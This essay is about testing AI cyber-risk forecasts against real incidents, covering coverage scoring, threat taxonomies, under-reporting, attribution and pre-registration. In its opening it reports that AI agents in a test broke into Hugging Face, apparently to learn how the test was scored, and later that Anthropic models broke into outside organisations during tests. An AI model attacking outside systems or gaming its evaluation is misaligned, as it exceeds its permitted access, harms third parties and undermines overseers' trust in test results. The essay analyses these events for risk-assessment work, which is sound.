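In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

All nine scenarios start with people who want money, secrets or disruption. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to rob or spy on Hugging Face, so the intrusion fits none of the scenarios. It shows that they leave out a way for an AI system to cause harm, but it gives no reason to change the estimates of how many ransomware groups there are or how likely a victim is to pay.

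Murray and colleagues made such a gap likely by favoring attacks that were already common when they chose their scenarios. They say that entirely new threats need a different approach. Their model can't easily include such threats because it calculates how much AI adds to an existing rate, and multiplying a baseline of zero attackers still gives zero.

The cyber models are meant to cover only nine kinds of attack by people, so they did not estimate the probability of the intrusion. Japan's hazard map failed more seriously when it left out a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, because it was meant to cover earthquakes there. A fair score would list the intrusion as a gap in coverage and leave the nine accuracy scores unchanged. But if someone presents the sum of the nine expected losses as the cyber risk from AI, the intrusion counts against that claim.

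Testers can score coverage separately, as the share of incidents that fit one of the model's scenarios. Suppose a tester finds 50 serious AI-related intrusions in a year, and 30 of them fit a scenario as written. Coverage is then 60%, and the model would miss the other 40% even if it predicted those 30 perfectly. The modellers need to write down each scenario's boundaries beforehand, because otherwise they could widen a scenario later to include a success or narrow it to exclude a failure.

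A modeller can also look for gaps before an incident exposes them. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that the usual cybersecurity frameworks assume human attackers and don't allow for an AI system that acts on its own. They describe an alternative by Wisakanto and colleagues that starts from the AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access instead of a list of familiar attacks. Assessors trace how each of these properties could lead to harm, then work backwards from each kind of harm to what would make it possible. This method might have identified the possibility of an AI agent attacking an outside company during a test, but listing more possibilities doesn't show how likely each one is.

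### 133 incidents out of 133

Lists of AI threats can also be tested for coverage, but a bad list must be able to fail the test. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 53 threats into nine domains. Huwyler applied the taxonomy to 133 incidents reported to the AI Incident Database, a public collection, between 30 May and 17 November 2025, and all of them fitted. Of these, 81 involved misuse, 36 unreliable outputs, seven supply-chain problems and nine other threats.

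The sample was large enough to reveal gaps in the taxonomy. If 5% of incidents had no place in it, the chance that all 133 would fit is about 0.1%. But the categories are so broad that almost any incident would fit. Misuse includes any use of AI for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes", and unreliable outputs include illogical or false answers that nobody provoked. A taxonomy with only two categories, intended and unintended harm, would also have classified all 133.

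The incidents were also not fully independent of the taxonomy. Huwyler had used the same database to help rank the threats within each domain, and his literature search ran until November 2025, the month the test period ended. His paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the test. According to the methods section, the incidents come from 2019 to 2025, and unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures. According to the results section, the incidents come from the dates given above, and misuse was most common while bias was rare.

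The 53 narrower threats would make a harder test. The Hugging Face intrusion could be classed as misuse if "unintended" purposes include those of the AI agents themselves. But the threats listed under misuse, such as deepfakes and disinformation, don't describe agents that attack a company to learn about their own test. Two people could sort next year's incidents separately, with "none of these" as an option, and publish how often they chose that option and how often they disagreed. Their results could be compared with those from the two-box scheme.

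### Incidents that nobody records

The AI Incident Database contains incidents that people notice and report. Huwyler suspects that bias and gradual loss of accuracy look rare in it because companies keep such failures to themselves. Records of cyberattacks have similar gaps. Murray and colleagues point out that criminals publicise only their successes, that victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, and that undetected attacks go unreported.

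The missing share can decide the verdict. The ransomware model implies 128 successful attacks a year without AI. Suppose a rival forecast says that AI has doubled this to 256, and the records for 2026 contain 40:

- if the records catch 20% of attacks, the forecasts imply 26 and 51 recorded attacks, and 40 favors the doubling by about 8 to 1
- if they catch 30%, the forecasts imply 38 and 77, and 40 favors no change by about 43,000 to 1

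Comparing two overlapping lists of incidents can help estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose police know of 60 attacks, insurers know of 40, and 20 are on both lists. The police list contains half of the insurers' cases, so it probably contains about half of all cases, which gives an estimated total of 120. The next year police know of 90, insurers know of 80, and 60 are on both lists. The number of known attacks has risen from 80 to 110, but the estimated total is still 120 (90 × 80/60), so all of the apparent increase came from better reporting.

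The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Insurers may require their customers to call the police, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. An uninsured firm that pays quietly won't be on either list. But if these biases stay the same from year to year, the change in the estimated total can still be informative.

New laws will fill some of the gaps. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office. Both laws rely on reports from AI developers, which often can't see what happens to a victim. The thresholds are also high. California's law is largely about deaths, injuries and catastrophic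 risks. It defines catastrophic risks as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more than a $100,000 ransom.

These laws are therefore more likely to help with rare, severe scenarios than with the frequent attacks that could test a model soonest. Even for severe incidents, a tester needs dates and details, but California's office only has to publish an anonymised summary each year. Jackson and colleagues add that the EU's code of practice asks companies for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

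### How much did AI contribute?

Even a complete list of attacks wouldn't show which ones AI made possible. Anthropic could see the espionage campaign because the attackers used its system. A victim sees only the intrusion, and an attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no records with any developer.

Instead of guessing, a tester can report the range that the evidence allows. Suppose investigators confirm AI use in ten of 40 attacks, rule it out in five and can't tell in the other 25. The share with AI is then somewhere between 25% and 88%. That can't refute a model that says 50%, but it does refute one that says 95%. Developers could narrow the range by checking their own logs against victims' reports. For phishing, researchers can also examine the messages, as Hao and colleagues (2025) did when they measured how many malicious emails came from language models in *Do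 spammers dream of electric sheep?*

The modelled losses also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI. In the invented example, where AI multiplied losses by 2.4, suppose that a quarter of the attackers had working access and were otherwise like the rest. The correct forecast would then be 1 + 0.25 × 1.4, or 1.35 times the original losses. An overall rise of 35% would match that forecast, but would look like a failure if compared with the 2.4 figure. Someone has to measure access separately, because a modeller who works it out from the losses can explain any result.

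The comparison with a world without AI gets harder every year. Murray and colleagues define their baseline as one in which attackers' AI can't solve even the easiest benchmark task they used. They argue that most of their data predates criminals' wide adoption of AI, but some of the ransomware figures are from 2024 and 2025. They also report that GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. If criminals were getting some help from AI by then, the baseline already includes part of AI's effect, and later losses will rise by less than the model predicts even if its estimate of that effect is correct.

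Crime also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. In two reports, Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments were above $1 billion in 2023 and about 36% lower a year later. If AI had raised payments by 50% over that year while other factors cut them by 36%, the total would have fallen by 4% (1.5 × 0.64 = 0.96), and AI's effect would have been almost invisible.

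A partial remedy is to score the pattern of losses across scenarios instead of the level in any one. This also tests the claim that Murray and colleagues are most willing to defend, since they consider their results more useful for comparing risks than as exact figures. In their models, losses fall in only two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. If losses did fall in exactly two, a random guess would have a one in 36 chance of naming both. A police operation that cut all cybercrime by a fifth wouldn't change the order of the scenarios, but one that targeted ransomware gangs would, so testers still need a list of such events.

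### New systems, new safeguards

Testers can wait for earthquakes to test a 50-year hazard map, but a cyber model's assumptions about AI may be out of date within months. The best remedy is to correct those assumptions the way climate scientists correct for emissions. The tester keeps the model's equations fixed, replaces the assumed AI capability with that of the systems attackers actually used, and reports the scores before and after the correction.

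That is possible only if the archive records exactly how a benchmark result becomes an input. Murray and colleagues ranked BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best system they considered had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would bring the total to 120, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

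"Current AI" also means different things in different versions of the model. On Cybench, the human experts' version sets it at a task that the fastest human team solved in 11 minutes. The simulated experts' version uses a 43-minute task that the human experts hadn't considered. On BountyBench, the human experts' version uses a task that the paper ranks 13th in one place and 16th in another. If the task ranks 16th, it is beyond the level assigned to the system, and the input would have to drop to a much easier task. A tester who discovers the discrepancy after seeing the 2026 losses could pick the rank that gives the better score.

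Safeguards also change. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model could include the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. They left it out because attackers could still get round the safeguards of leading systems. If safeguards later stop attackers and losses fall below the forecast, the original forecast should keep its poor score as a forecast of losses. A second score, corrected for the change in safeguards, can show whether the other estimates were sound.

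### Warnings that work

A risk model may also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a model predicts that 25% of attacks on a certain type of firm will succeed, and many firms respond by fixing the weakness. Of the next 1,000 attacks, 600 hit firms with the fix and 5% of those succeed, while 400 hit firms without it and 25% of those succeed. That makes 130 successes, about half the 250 forecast, even though the model's estimate was correct for unprotected firms.

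Modellers can prepare for this by forecasting outcomes with and without the defence, and by recording which firms adopted it. Comparing those firms with the rest is an imperfect test, because firms that ignore warnings may have other weaknesses. Issuing the warning in some regions a few months before others would give a cleaner test, but nobody should delay an urgent warning for that purpose.

The espionage campaign raises the same difficulty. Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts and notified the affected organisations. The small number of successes therefore reflects that response as well as the attackers' ability, so a tester can't assume that an undisturbed campaign would succeed as rarely.

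### Simulated experts who may know the answer

Language models create a new way for a later event to leak into a test. A human expert who hears about an attack knows that it has influenced her, but people who ask a language model for a forecast may not realise that its training data might include reports of the attack.

Paleka and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that such leakage makes it hard to trust tests in which language models forecast past events. Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date isn't enough, because it can't reliably separate information from before that date from later information. A search tool meant to return only old pages can also let in newer information.

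The original espionage estimates are fairly safe from this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out before Anthropic announced the campaign, so its training data couldn't have included the announcement. But Murray and colleagues plan to publish their code and prompts, and someone may well repeat the exercise with a newer system. If that system predicts that AI will help state spies, its training data may have included reports of AI doing so, and a better score wouldn't show that the system was better at forecasting.

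A tester can reduce the risk that information about the event affects a system's estimate by using estimates saved before the event, or by running an old system without internet access. The tester can also question the system about unrelated news from the weeks after its stated training cutoff. Correct answers would show that the cutoff is unreliable, but wrong answers wouldn't prove that the training data contained nothing about the attack. The prompts also need checking, because a scenario description rewritten after an attack may steer even an old system towards the right answer.

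### "Very low", then "low"

AI companies also publish risk judgements without numbers. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. It rated the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, as "very low" before the disclosures and "low" afterwards.

The order of events doesn't establish that the break-ins caused the change. A company may also raise such a rating because its newer systems are more capable, or because it has less confidence in its safeguards.

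Neither rating can be scored as it stands, because neither gives a probability. The change from "very low" to "low" would be a tenfold increase if the terms meant yearly chances of 0.1% and 1%, but only a doubling if they meant 1% and 2%. The ratings also concern harm far worse than these break-ins, which are closer to the near misses that nuclear regulators count.

A more useful statement would have given the probability that one of the company's systems would enter an outside organisation's network without permission in the next six months. That forecast could then have been checked against the July disclosures. A company that had said 1% would have had to explain why its estimate was so low. An estimate of 30% would have looked worse when it was published, but it could have shown that the company understood its systems fairly well.

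### A protocol for the next test

Modellers could avoid many of these problems by settling four things before the incidents happen.

1. **A dated archive.** The modellers deposit the code, prompts, benchmark inputs and every expert's estimates with an independent body, along with the exact version of any AI system that supplied estimates. If some of the material could help attackers, they can keep it private and publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and different levels of disclosure for different readers, which would suit such an archive.

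2. **Scoreable claims.** Each claim gives a quantity, a period, a source and a probability. For ransomware, one claim could be that 30% of recorded victims in a given year will pay, with a 90% range. Another could name the scenarios in which losses will rise fastest. The modellers also choose a benchmark forecast, such as last year's figures repeated, and calculate how often the test would catch a model that is wrong by a factor of two. If the power is only 20%, they can look for more data or a different claim before the year begins.

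3. **Rules for incidents.** The rules say what counts as one attack, which matters when 700 agents take part in the same intrusion. They set the boundaries of each scenario, the evidence needed to say that AI was involved and the treatment of unclear cases. They also fix the date on which the tester will take the loss figures, since early estimates often change. Incidents outside every scenario go on a separate list, and two people who don't know the forecasts sort the cases independently.

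4. **Scoring before updating.** When the period ends, the tester scores the archived version, first with its original inputs and then with the measured capabilities and access. Only after publishing both scores do the modellers add the incidents to their data or write a new scenario. The old version stays in the archive, and the tester scores it again the next year beside its replacement and the benchmark.
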